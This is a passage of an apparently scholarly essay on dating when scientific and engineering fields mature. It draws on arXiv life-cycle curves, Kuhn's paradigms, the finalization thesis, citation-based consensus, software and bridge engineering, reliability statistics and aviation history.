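Years are counted from the field's first arXiv paper. Here *α* is the year of the peak, not the densification exponent, and *β* sets the width of the curve. Singh and colleagues divided the area under the curve at 2.5, 16, 50 and 84 percent to get five stages: creation, adoption, peak, early decay and late decay. For a field that peaks in year 15 with a *β* of 5, creation lasts until about year 8.5, adoption until year 12, the peak stage until year 17 and early decay until year 24.

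Papers from the creation stage combined more distant subjects and had smaller teams, with about two authors compared with 4.5 in late decay. This supports the idea that the stages are meaningful, although teams have been getting larger across science anyway. The stage boundaries come from the literature on how innovations spread. In any fitted curve, the adoption stage lasts 0.70 times *β* and the peak stage 0.97 times *β*, so the data determine how long the stages last but not their relative lengths.

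To be included, a field needed at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and a peak at least three years from either end of the data. Only 72 of the 175 fields met those conditions, and 66 of the 72 fitted the curve acceptably, which is 92 percent of the fields tested but only 38 percent of the original list. The conditions make sense for studying completed cycles, but they are a serious problem for estimating a base rate because they remove any field that was still rising in 2018, and slow fields are more likely to be among those.

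Using shares also makes "decay" sound worse than it is. Because arXiv grows by about 12 percent a year, a field whose share shrinks by 10 percent a year still publishes slightly more papers each year. The starting dates partly reflect when a community began using arXiv, which opened in 1991, centuries after combinatorics began. Singh and colleagues warn against treating their results as representative of science as a whole, and a forecaster should check a field's earlier history before taking its founding date from them.

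### Finding new fields sooner

A forecaster studying a young field needs an indicator that works before the peak or the plateau. Researchers most often look for fast growth, according to *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026), but they have to decide how fast is fast enough. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) counts the top-scoring 1 percent of keyword clusters as emerging fields. This relative threshold is convenient for comparing countries, but it fixes the proportion of emerging fields in advance.

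Other recent methods look for changes in how publications relate to one another. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings*, used citations to map which journals were close to each other in each decade. New clusters of journals showed AIDS research and nanotechnology emerging in the 1980s. Each map covers a whole decade, so the method can't distinguish a field founded in 1981 from one founded in 1989. It is therefore better for checking a date than for setting one.

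Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, used finer time steps. They linked two older papers whenever a newer one cited both, then measured modularity, the extent to which those links stay inside separate clusters. Modularity should fall when a new field draws together literatures that researchers used to cite separately, and it did in all three areas they studied. In superstring theory, the fall coincided with the breakthrough that physicists date to the mid-1980s. Because the method relies on reference lists, it could also work for fields whose members publish alone. However, three areas are a small sample, and Nakajima and colleagues present the method only as a way to describe a field's emergence afterwards.

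Most such methods look better than they are because their designers already know which fields grew. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, proposes fixing a list of topics and the rule for judging it before anyone can know the outcome. A topic succeeds if its yearly number of papers at least triples within three years and reaches at least 100. Only 1.4 percent of the PubMed topics he tracked did that. On past data, 85 of his detector's 120 picks succeeded, compared with about 27 for random picks from the same candidates. But he already knew those outcomes when he developed the detector, and he hasn't published how it works. The first results for topics chosen in advance are due in early 2029.

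Gracia found only one earlier study that had set its criteria and then tested its picks against later data. About 27 percent of the picks were right, compared with a base rate of 13.5 percent. That is better than chance but far too unreliable for deciding which young topics will become fields.

Even computed dates for the start of a field can be decades apart. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir won approval in December 2013. The TIME model dates the initiation of the literature on the drug's target to 1986, while Gracia's detector dates the rise of the drug itself as a topic to July 2011. Approval therefore took 27 years if the field is research on the virus's proteins, or 29 months if it is research on this one compound.

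### Using a computed date

Computed dates are repeatable only if the data stay the same, and databases change constantly. Gracia reran his program after a few weeks of PubMed updates and got the same 20 topics, but eight had changed places. Anyone using these methods should save the records along with the search terms and the date of the search. Running both a narrower and a broader search also helps, because the difference between the results shows how much the founding date depends on how broadly the field is defined.

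The co-authorship test is the most practical of the three main methods for forecasting a young field, because a giant component can be visible while the field is still growing. The TIME model and the arXiv curve are more useful for checking historians' dates for past fields.

None of these methods can show that a field's results work. Papers accumulate when a subject is useful, but also when it is fashionable, well funded or full of unresolved arguments. Growth may slow because researchers have answered the main questions, as McNamee and colleagues suggest, or because they have given up on them. To find out when outsiders could rely on a field, a forecaster has to look at how well its methods worked for other people.

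## When a science counts as mature: agreement, settled theory and the risk of circularity

Philosophers and sociologists of science have usually defined a mature science by how much its researchers agree, or by how complete its main theory is. Either definition can provide an end date for measuring how long a field took to mature. But the two dates can be a century apart, and neither is closely related to when people outside the field could use its results.

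### Agreement on where to start

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn (1962) called the acquisition of a paradigm "a sign of maturity". A paradigm, in his original sense, is an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, everyone who wrote about light had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and argue with competing schools. Afterwards, physicists could do normal science, working on the puzzles that the paradigm suggested.

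Kuhn's most detailed example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of it as there were leading experimenters. Some thought attraction was basic and repulsion a mechanical side effect, while others thought both were basic. A few concentrated on conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid, which led some of them to try bottling it. In the early 1740s at least two people independently invented the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin explained how the jar worked, and that success did more than anything else to win over the next generation. But his theory couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. So a field can mature in Kuhn's sense with an incomplete or even wrong theory, provided people stop arguing about where to begin.

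A historian can look for several signs of this change. Researchers leave the explanation of first principles to textbooks. They write short articles for colleagues instead of books for the educated public, and laypeople can no longer follow the work. Rival schools stop attracting recruits. Jean-Antoine Nollet was the most influential researcher on electricity in continental Europe around 1750, but according to Franklin, he lived to be the last member of his school except for one pupil.

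New journals, societies and university courses often appear at about the same time. Kuhn thought they were good evidence of a field's maturity only from the early nineteenth century until shortly before he wrote, when they became prestigious in their own right. He also excluded fields such as medicine and law, which exist to meet an outside need. A new field today may well have a journal before its members agree on anything, so its first journal is a poor guide to its maturity.

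### Why historians get different dates

Kuhn wrote that the study of electricity matured "sometime between 1740 and 1780". If the field began with Stephen Gray's discovery of conduction in 1729, that took 11 to 51 years. For most other fields he gave a person's name instead of a year, and admitted that the choice of name was somewhat arbitrary. He was also inconsistent about the study of motion, crediting its first paradigm to Aristotle in one passage and dating it to the Middle Ages, at least 800 years later, in another.

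Much of the difficulty is deciding which disagreements are fundamental. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids instead of one. Electricians remained divided over this for many years, but they soon decided that no experiment could settle it, and both sides continued their research. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the laws of combining weights while arguing, sometimes bitterly, about whether atoms existed. A historian who counts these disagreements as disputes over foundations will date the maturity of both fields later than Kuhn would.

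It can also be unclear whose agreement matters. In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn accepted that no physics community existed before the mid-nineteenth century, so it makes little sense to ask when physicists agreed about anything before then. He also admitted that his definitions were circular, because he had defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share and a scientific community as people who share a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, from its conferences, letters, circulated drafts and citations, and then asking what its members have in common. The co-authorship methods described earlier can help identify the community.

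By the time he wrote the postscript, Kuhn thought that competing schools have paradigms too, and that a field matures when it gets the kind that supplies puzzles and gives skilled researchers good reason to expect solutions. This is probably more accurate, but it makes dating harder in another way, because a historian then has to judge how well a paradigm guides research, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

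### A theory finished enough to use

In 1973 Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, of a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, proposed a later milestone. They wanted to know when outsiders can sensibly set a science's goals, a process they called finalization, from the Latin *finis*, meaning end or purpose.

The group's essays, collected in English as *Finalization in science* (Krohn, Schäfer and colleagues, 1983), divide a field's development into three phases. In the explorative phase, no theory is strong enough to organize the field, so researchers test and classify whatever interests them or their patrons. In the paradigmatic phase, a research programme determines which problems matter and in what order. The post-paradigmatic phase begins when a general theory has solved the field's fundamental problems. That theory makes many new problems solvable but gives no reason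 to prefer one to another, so researchers can choose among them according to practical goals.

The group called such a theory "closed", meaning that small changes could no longer improve it and only a new theoretical structure could. The 1973 article listed theoretical maturity as one of three causes of finalization. The other two were that some fields, such as psychology, had partly given up on causal explanation, and that some problems required ecological as well as analytical methods.

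Fluid mechanics, one of the book's case studies, shows how long the last step can take. George Stokes published general equations for the flow of viscous fluids in 1845, but nobody could solve them for most of the shapes engineers cared about. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that viscosity matters mainly in a thin layer next to a surface, which eventually made it possible to calculate the drag on a wing. The basic theory was therefore in place for 59 years before aircraft designers had a workable way to apply it. The Wright brothers based their wings on their own wind-tunnel measurements instead, and flew eight months before Prandtl presented his idea.

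The Starnberg group built on Kuhn's account, so the explorative phase it describes should end when a field acquires what Kuhn called its first paradigm. The table compares the dates of the two events, using the years of the main publications where Kuhn gave only names.

| Field | First paradigm, according to Kuhn | End of exploration, according to the Starnberg group |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Aristotle (4th century BC), or the Middle Ages | Newton (1687) |
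| Chemistry | Boyle and Boerhaave (1661–1732) | Lavoisier, Proust and Dalton (1789–1808) |
| Electricity | Franklin and his successors (1740–1780) | Maxwell (1865) |
| Heredity | More recent than the others; no date | The double helix (1953) |

The dates for chemistry are at least 57 years apart, and those for electricity at least 85. Some of the gap for electricity is because the group was dating electrodynamics, which covers much more than Franklin's work on static charge. Even so, two forecasters could both say they used "the first organizing theory" and get base rates that differ by more than the whole forecast.

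The finalization thesis set off a bitter dispute in Germany between 1976 and 1982, mainly because opponents thought it would subordinate free inquiry to the dominant social or political interests. For dating, a more important objection is that the group never gave a convincing account of what makes a theory complete. Newtonian mechanics seemed complete until relativity and quantum theory replaced it for very fast and very small things. It still holds within its own domain, as defenders of closed theories can point out, but nobody knew the limits of that domain until the later theories existed. Historians can therefore date the closing of a theory, like a first lasting result, only in hindsight.

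### Defining the counterexamples away

The word "mature" is also important in the debate over scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Since many successful theories have turned out to be wrong, they often restrict this view to mature sciences.

Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed a dozen theories that once worked well but whose central ingredients, as far as anyone can now tell, don't exist. They include the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and the theory of the optical ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. The ether theory had led to the very surprising and correct prediction that the shadow of a round disc has a bright spot at its centre.

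Laudan objected that realists could use the word "mature" to dismiss any counterexample. Władysław Krajewski, for example, counted a science as mature once each new theory contained its predecessor as a limiting case, meaning that the old theory's results follow from the new one under special conditions. Krajewski admitted that this made it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their old theories. He thought historians could still test whether every science eventually matures. But Laudan pointed out that no historical evidence could refute that claim, because a science that hasn't matured yet might always do so later.

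Claims about base rates can be abused in the same way. A forecaster who is sure that fields take at least 30 years to mature can say that any field that settled down in ten wasn't really mature. If a forecaster is instead sure that every field eventually matures, they can explain any failure by saying the field needs more time.

Laudan had two further objections to the restriction. First, realists had set out to explain why science in general succeeds, and immature sciences have successes too. Second, several of his examples came from nineteenth-century physics, which is surely mature if any science is.

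### Does an independent take-off point help?

In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Stathis Psillos defined maturity in a way that doesn't depend on whether a theory survived. A discipline matures at its "take-off point", a phrase he took from the philosopher Richard Boyd. By then researchers share well-entrenched background beliefs that mark out the subject and limit the theories anyone can seriously propose. Rival theories normally share them too. For the study of heat, Psillos names three: perpetual motion is impossible, heat flows only from warm bodies to cold ones, and Newton's mechanics is correct.

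He also tightened the standard for success by requiring a theory to predict a fact that its inventors didn't use in constructing it, whether or not that fact was already known. Fitting known facts isn't enough, because anyone can build a theory around them.

This definition of maturity is not empty. Psillos uses it to remove humoral medicine and an early theory of static electricity from Laudan's list, but he concedes that the caloric theory and the optical ether pass both his tests. A rigged definition would have excluded them too. He therefore needs a separate argument for these two theories, that the parts responsible for their success survive in modern physics. Kyle Stanford (2003) thinks that replies of this kind achieve "only Pyrrhic victories", since philosophers identify the successful parts by looking at what later science kept.

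The take-off point is less convincing as a way of finding a date. Psillos leaves the date to historical research and allows that it may be a period instead of a moment, but he doesn't say how entrenched a belief has to be. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual-motion machines in 1775, which suggests that its members had decided such machines were impossible. Rudolf Clausius didn't make the flow of heat from warm to cold a basic law of physics until 1850, when the caloric theory was already losing support. A historian who picks a date near 1775 will count the caloric theory as mature, and therefore as a problem for realism, while one who picks 1850 can dismiss it as immature. So Laudan's objection returns unless someone sets the threshold for "well-entrenched" before checking which theories it would exclude.

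### Measuring agreement from citations

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to find out when scientists come to treat a claim as fact, without asking experts. They collected the papers on a disputed question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and mapped which papers cited which. Then they looked for camps, groups of papers that mostly cite one another. They measured the importance of the camps with modularity, the same quantity that Nakajima and colleagues used to study emerging fields:

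modularity = share of links inside camps − share expected by chance

Shwed and Bearman found that internal divisions in a citation network become less important to the network as a whole as a consensus forms. Their cases included the now accepted claims that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not cause it. Modularity measures such divisions as the share of citations that stay inside camps minus the share expected by chance. If 80 percent stay inside and chance alone would put 50 percent there, modularity is 0.3. If the share inside later falls to 55 percent, modularity drops to 0.05, and the division into camps hardly matters any more.

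Fields reach consensus in different ways. In their later article *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman describe smoking research in the 1950s as cyclical because it stagnated around old questions. Climate research moved in a spiral, with each answer quickly raising questions in new areas. Research on autism and vaccines was flat because researchers kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. A steady flow of new papers there would wrongly suggest that scientists were still undecided.

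The smoking case also shows that people can use a result before the literature settles. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and that was good enough evidence for a smoker thinking of quitting.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that the method treats a missing citation as disagreement. It also doesn't separate approving citations from critical ones. These problems are serious. Two papers may not cite each other because they cover different topics, and opponents in a heated dispute may cite each other constantly. The method is also designed for single claims, so to date a whole field with it, someone would have to choose the claims that define the field, and that choice could easily move the date by decades.

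### Agreement, usefulness and the order of work

Even if we knew exactly when a field reached agreement, we wouldn't know when it became useful. European physicians broadly agreed for more than a thousand years that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, so they bled their patients, usually to no benefit. Laudan counts the structural geology of 1920 to 1960 as a successful science, even though most geologists then wrongly denied that continents move sideways. Smiths had been making steel for over two thousand years before chemists worked out in the 1780s that it depends on carbon.

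Genetics also departed from the usual order of events. Counting from 1900, the field took 15 years to get a shared framework, if that means the 1915 textbook in which Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students set out the chromosome theory. Bateson resisted the theory for about six more years. The field took 26 years to produce a company selling hybrid maize and 53 to reach the double helix, which the Starnberg group considered only the end of exploration. A funder who wants better crops should use the 26-year figure, because the 53-year figure would make the wait look twice as long as it was.

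When a field has many defensible dates, forecasters can easily choose the ones that confirm what they already believe. Suppose five invented fields reached agreement after 12, 25, 30, 35 and 48 years, an average of 30. A forecaster who expects fields to be slow decides on a second look that the agreement at 12 years was superficial and changes the figure to 40, which raises the average to 35.6. The revision sounds reasonable, but the forecaster never looked as hard at the 48-year case, where there may have been an equally good argument for an earlier date.

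As with the founding rule, the best protection against circularity is to write the maturity criterion down first, in terms that don't depend on how the field turned out. A criterion for agreement might be "the first year in which three standard textbooks, by authors at different institutions, teach the same core methods, provided that standard textbooks still teach them ten years later." It also helps if whoever dates the fields doesn't know what answer the forecaster hopes for. If the rule gives an absurd date for some field, the forecaster can change the rule, but then has to date every field again, including the ones whose dates looked right.

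## When practical output counts as reliable

Someone who wants to know when a field became useful can look for reliable practical output, whether or not its researchers agreed. Output is reliable if people other than its inventors can use it repeatedly, with a known and acceptable failure rate. A field usually acquires these properties one at a time, so the forecaster has to decide how much to require. The table lists six possible criteria, roughly from weakest to strongest.

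| Criterion | Record that dates it | How a field can meet it too early |
|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | Publication, patent or public trial | The inventors show the one attempt in fifty that worked |
| First use outside the laboratory | First sale, patient or installation | The inventors stay on site to keep it running |
| Repeated use by others | Reports from unconnected groups | Groups that failed don't publish |
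| Routine use by ordinary practitioners | Sales figures, surveys, training courses | Practitioners adopt a method that doesn't work |
| Published standards | First edition of the standard | A committee agrees on a method before anyone has shown its value |
| Measured failure rate below a stated limit | Trial results or operating logs | The trials are too few, or easier than real use |

Even the weaker criteria can give dates that are decades apart. Corn Belt farmers were routinely using hybrid maize only about 25 years after Shull described the crossing method.

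Only a measured failure rate shows how well something works, because the other criteria concern what people did with it. Bloodletting, for example, would meet the criterion of routine use, and the textbooks of the physicians who practiced it would count as standards. Practitioners in most older fields did not count their failures, so a forecaster comparing many historical fields will often have to settle for routine use by ordinary practitioners, together with some evidence that the users got what they wanted. Use by ordinary practitioners is a better test than use by experts, who can get good results from a poor method.

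### How craft becomes engineering

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has spent decades asking when a practice becomes engineering. In her lecture slides *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, she describes engineering as growing out of craft and commerce. Craftspeople learn from trial and error and pass on what worked. When a market develops, producers also need management and production techniques. Their commercial problems give scientists something to explain, and engineering emerges once designers can draw on the organized knowledge that results. That knowledge can include well-tested experience, though engineers prefer science where it exists.

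Three of the characteristics Shaw lists can serve as tests of maturity: codified knowledge shapes design decisions, reference works make that knowledge available, and analysis of a design predicts how the finished product will behave. Reference works matter because they let even novices handle routine designs and leave the harder projects to more talented people, as Shaw told Gibbs (1994) in *Software's Chronic Crisis*. Shaw also lists trade-offs forced by limited time and money, but these don't help date a field because every craft has them too.

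Her main example is bridges. Vitruvius wrote a treatise on building around 25 BC, but Roman builders didn't use mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape. They learned from failures and repairs, and their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. From the Renaissance on, builders wanted longer spans and lighter structures, and relied on rules of thumb about proportions. Brunelleschi tried to explain arches and domes in the fifteenth century, and Galileo studied beams in the seventeenth.

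According to Shaw, the hardest problem was identifying the right basic concepts, such as force. Pierre Varignon and Isaac Newton showed how forces combine, which made a theory of statics possible by about 1700. Bending required a separate theory of the strength of materials. Shaw's timeline then lists tables of material properties by 1750, formal analysis of a bridge structure by 1850, a worked-out method of structural analysis by 1900 and a systematic theory by 1950. Pennsylvania's transport department now requires engineers to design simple bridges with the department's own software.

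In the timeline, Shaw mistakenly dates a good theory of the strength of materials to 1700 and credits it to Charles-Augustin de Coulomb and Claude-Louis Navier. Coulomb was born in 1736 and Navier in 1785. Coulomb presented his main paper on the subject in 1773, and Navier published his lectures in 1826. So the gap between that theory and the formal analysis of a bridge in 1850 was 24 to 77 years, not 150.

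Shaw's tests also give very different dates for the same field. Bridge building had a reference work by 25 BC, but for more than 1,700 years after that it had no analysis that could predict how a bridge would behave. People relied on Roman bridges throughout that time. It is hard to judge how reliable those bridges were, because the surviving ones don't include those that collapsed.

Long experience with a type of structure doesn't guarantee that a changed design will be reliable. The iron bridge at Coalbrookdale went up in 1779. In 1847, a railway bridge with cast-iron girders over the River Dee in Chester collapsed under a train, killing five people. Builders had put up many successful iron bridges by then, but few had carried trains on long girders.

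### Software engineering and software architecture

The term "software engineering" came into wide use after a 1968 conference sponsored by the NATO Science Committee. The organizers chose it to draw attention to how badly software projects were going, and Shaw calls it an aspiration rather than a description. (By some accounts, the programmer Margaret Hamilton had coined it a few years earlier.) In 1990, 22 years after the conference, Shaw, in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, judged that software engineering was "not yet a true engineering discipline". She reached much the same verdict in a 2015 talk, as reported in InfoQ's *Software – Is it "Engineering" Yet?*

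By then software had codified knowledge and plenty of textbooks, and Shaw granted that it was an engineering discipline in some respects. But it failed on public safety, because people expect engineering to provide enough assurance to protect the public's health, safety and welfare, and software developers couldn't do so consistently. Her slides list 378 American data leaks in 2016, an update that destroyed a Japanese X-ray satellite, and a bank's failure to process 275,000 salary payments. Software engineering had therefore still not matured almost half a century after it was named.

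That verdict is reasonable for critical software, but a list of disasters doesn't show how often software fails. Bridges still collapse occasionally, and nobody concludes that civil engineering is immature. The verdict also covers teams of very different quality. Gibbs described a team writing software for the space shuttle that could reliably predict how many bugs would turn up in each new version, at a time when 90 percent of American programmers didn't count their mistakes. A forecaster dating the maturity of software engineering would therefore put it before 1994 for the best teams, but find that the profession as a whole hasn't matured yet.

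Shaw has dated software architecture, one part of the field, much more favourably. It is the study of how to organize large programs, for example as a series of layers or as a chain of steps that pass data along. In *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, Shaw and Clements (2006) date its basic research from 1985 and its popularization, with commercial products and a growing user community, from 2000. That gap of 15 years is at the short end of the 15 to 20 that Samuel Redwine and William Riddle had found typical for software technologies.

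The length of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. In a footnote, Shaw and Clements explain that they discounted foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s. In 1968, Edsger Dijkstra described an operating system built in layers, and counting from his paper would make the wait 32 years. Shaw and Clements's defence is that the older ideas had already gone through their own 15-to-20-year cycles. But a historian who can choose where each cycle begins can divide almost any long history into cycles of the expected length.

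Their account also shows how a standard can arrive too early. UML, a notation for diagrams of software, became the industry standard "for better or (many would say) for worse". In 2006 it still lacked robust tools for checking that diagrams were consistent or for connecting them to the code. A forecaster who judged maturity by published standards would have called the field mature before its standard notation was much use for predicting how a program would behave.

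### Why readiness levels don't grade a field

NASA rates the maturity of technologies on a nine-level scale that other government agencies have adopted. Mankins (1995) describes the levels in *Technology Readiness Levels*. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 3, analysis and laboratory experiments support the concept, and at level 6 a prototype works in a relevant environment, which may be on the ground or in space. A finished system reaches level 8 by passing its tests and level 9 by flying a successful mission.

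The levels describe one device in one setting, so the date a device reaches level 9 is a poor choice for a field's maturity point. NASA's *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion* calls a level a description of the "performance history" of a particular system or part. If engineers put a flight-proven system into a different spacecraft and a different environment, it drops to level 5, at least until they can show that the new conditions are close to the old ones. Mankins notes that a new engine for an existing launch vehicle also has to start again at a lower level.

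There is no obvious way to combine these grades into one for a whole field. NASA gives a system the level of its least mature part, but a field graded that way would stay near level 1 as long as anyone in it was trying something new. If a field were graded by its best device, rocketry would count as mature from its first successful mission. The levels also don't include a failure rate. A system can reach level 9 with a single mission, because that level covers the last small fixes after launch, which Mankins expects to take about 30 days.

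### A rate, a setting and a confidence level

Others can check a forecaster's claim that something is reliable only if the forecaster says how often it may fail, where people will use it, and how confident we can be given the evidence.

How to measure reliability depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may sit idle for years, they suggest the chance that it fails when needed. A telephone exchange needs a limit on total downtime, but such a limit can mislead for air traffic control, where many short outages are probably more dangerous than a few long ones with the same total.

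A product's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. Safety tests of AI models have a similar problem. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to state exactly what they are claiming, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

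A confidence level is necessary because a clean record may be luck. Suppose a procedure has the same chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 20 trials, the rule gives 15 percent and the exact formula gives 14 percent. With one trial, only the exact formula makes sense, and it gives 95 percent, so a single successful mission is weak evidence of reliability.

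Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 99 percent confidence, it takes about 4,600. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700 trials to support the same limit at 95 percent confidence.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to keyhole surgery, which was then spreading quickly. They looked at well-known reports of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the reports, which by the rule corresponds to about 750 and 25 patients respectively. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing appendixes. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements "premature or even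 irresponsible" when they relied on single studies.

Keyhole surgery had passed the test of repeated use by others even though some published series couldn't rule out a catastrophe rate of one in eight patients. Pooling the series would have lowered this limit, but only if surgeons who'd had a catastrophe were as likely to publish as those who hadn't. However, 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit and shouldn't be mistaken for a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

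Under this rule, the measured date of maturity depends partly on how often people use a technique. If the criterion is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a technique that people use 100 times a year needs 30 years without a failure to meet it, while an equally safe technique with 3,000 uses a year needs one. It is best to use the end of this failure-free run as the date of maturity, because a funder or a patient usually cares about when people had good reason to rely on the technique. The start of the run should also be recorded, since a historian could argue that the technique was already that safe, although nobody could have known it then.

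### One failure in a billion hours

Some limits are so strict that no practical amount of testing can show a product meets them. The most commonly quoted limit for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That limit isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

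By the rule of three, supporting that limit takes three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a requirement ten times as strict in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in software that just met this requirement.

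| Copies running at once | Time to log three billion clean hours | Butler and Finelli's average wait for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 34,200 years | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years | 114 years |

Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. Data from aircraft in service also accumulate too slowly. The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example flies about 3.3 million hours a year, so it would have to fly for around 900 years without a failure to demonstrate the required reliability.

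Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which take the time between failures, as programmers find and fix bugs, and predict how reliable the repaired program will be. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement. But as a program improves, its remaining bugs show up less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

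Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Versions tested to a fairly modest standard can therefore be far more reliable together than alone, but only if their failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict, presumably because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of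 a problem.

Their programs were much less reliable than flight software, so better programs might behave differently. Testing this would require measuring how often two good versions fail together, which would happen so rarely that the test would again take far too long. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show the independence assumption is wrong for unreliable software but can never show it is right for ultra-reliable software.

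Their argument doesn't apply to every system. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it needs only 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement. Flight controls, by contrast, handle ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in many others.

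### What engineers rely on instead

Since testing can't settle the matter, certifiers mostly rely on how developers built the software. Standards such as DO-178B in aviation and IEC 61508 in industry prescribe development practices, which are stricter for more critical systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) consider following such practices a sensible way to get good software. But they found little hard evidence of how much the practices help, and users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what reliability a developer could claim after following it.

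Engineers also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. According to Gibbs, the French company GEC Alsthom used it for software controlling the speed and switching of 6,000 trains. The company still ran tests, because people make mistakes in proofs and a specification may not anticipate everything that happens on a railway. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was tracking how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

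Faster computers can now simulate far more hours of operation than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini welcome this, but point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can detect wrong ones. Butler and Finelli thought the choice between formal verification and voting would have to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

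A forecaster who requires proof of fewer than one failure in a billion hours will find no maturity point for flight software, even though airlines and passengers rely on it daily. A regulator's first approval provides a date, but only for when the regulator came to trust the developers' methods. For comparing fields, it is better to set a limit that ordinary operating records can support, such as one serious failure in 1,000 uses, and to apply it only where the people using the result would accept that rate.

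## How far the definitions move the answer

A forecaster with several defensible founding events and maturity criteria can list the events as the rows of a table and the criteria as the columns, so that each cell gives one possible time from founding to maturity. Aviation is a good first example because its main events are famous and well dated.

In 1799 George Cayley engraved a silver disc with a design for a flying machine that had fixed wings, a tail and separate paddles for propulsion. Otto Lilienthal began gliding near Potsdam in 1891, and the Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. The table gives the number of years from each of these events to four possible maturity points.

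| Founding event | First scheduled airline (1914) | DC-3 airliner enters service (1936) | Flying-qualities specification (1943) | Passenger death rate stays below a set limit (1956) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley's design (1799) | 115 | 137 | 144 | 157 |
| Lilienthal's glides (1891) | 23 | **45** | 52 | 65 |
| The Wrights' flight (1903) | 11 | 33 | 40 | 53 |

The limit in the last column is one passenger death per 100 million passenger-miles on scheduled domestic flights in the United States. Airlines had to stay below it for five years in a row. They first got below it in 1952 and stayed there through 1956. A stricter limit of one fatal accident per million flights would make the date roughly half a century later, because airliners worldwide still had about six per million in 1970.

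Aviation therefore took from 11 to 157 years to mature, or 11 to 144 without the last column. Replacing Cayley with the Wrights subtracts 104 years from the figure in every column, while replacing the first airline with the death-rate limit adds 42 years in every row. The choice of founding event seems to matter more, but only because Cayley is included. Without his row, the founding events are 12 years apart, while the maturity points are still 42 years apart. An earlier founding event than Cayley is also possible, since Embry-Riddle's *History of Aircraft & Aviation* traces the roots of the subject back many centuries.

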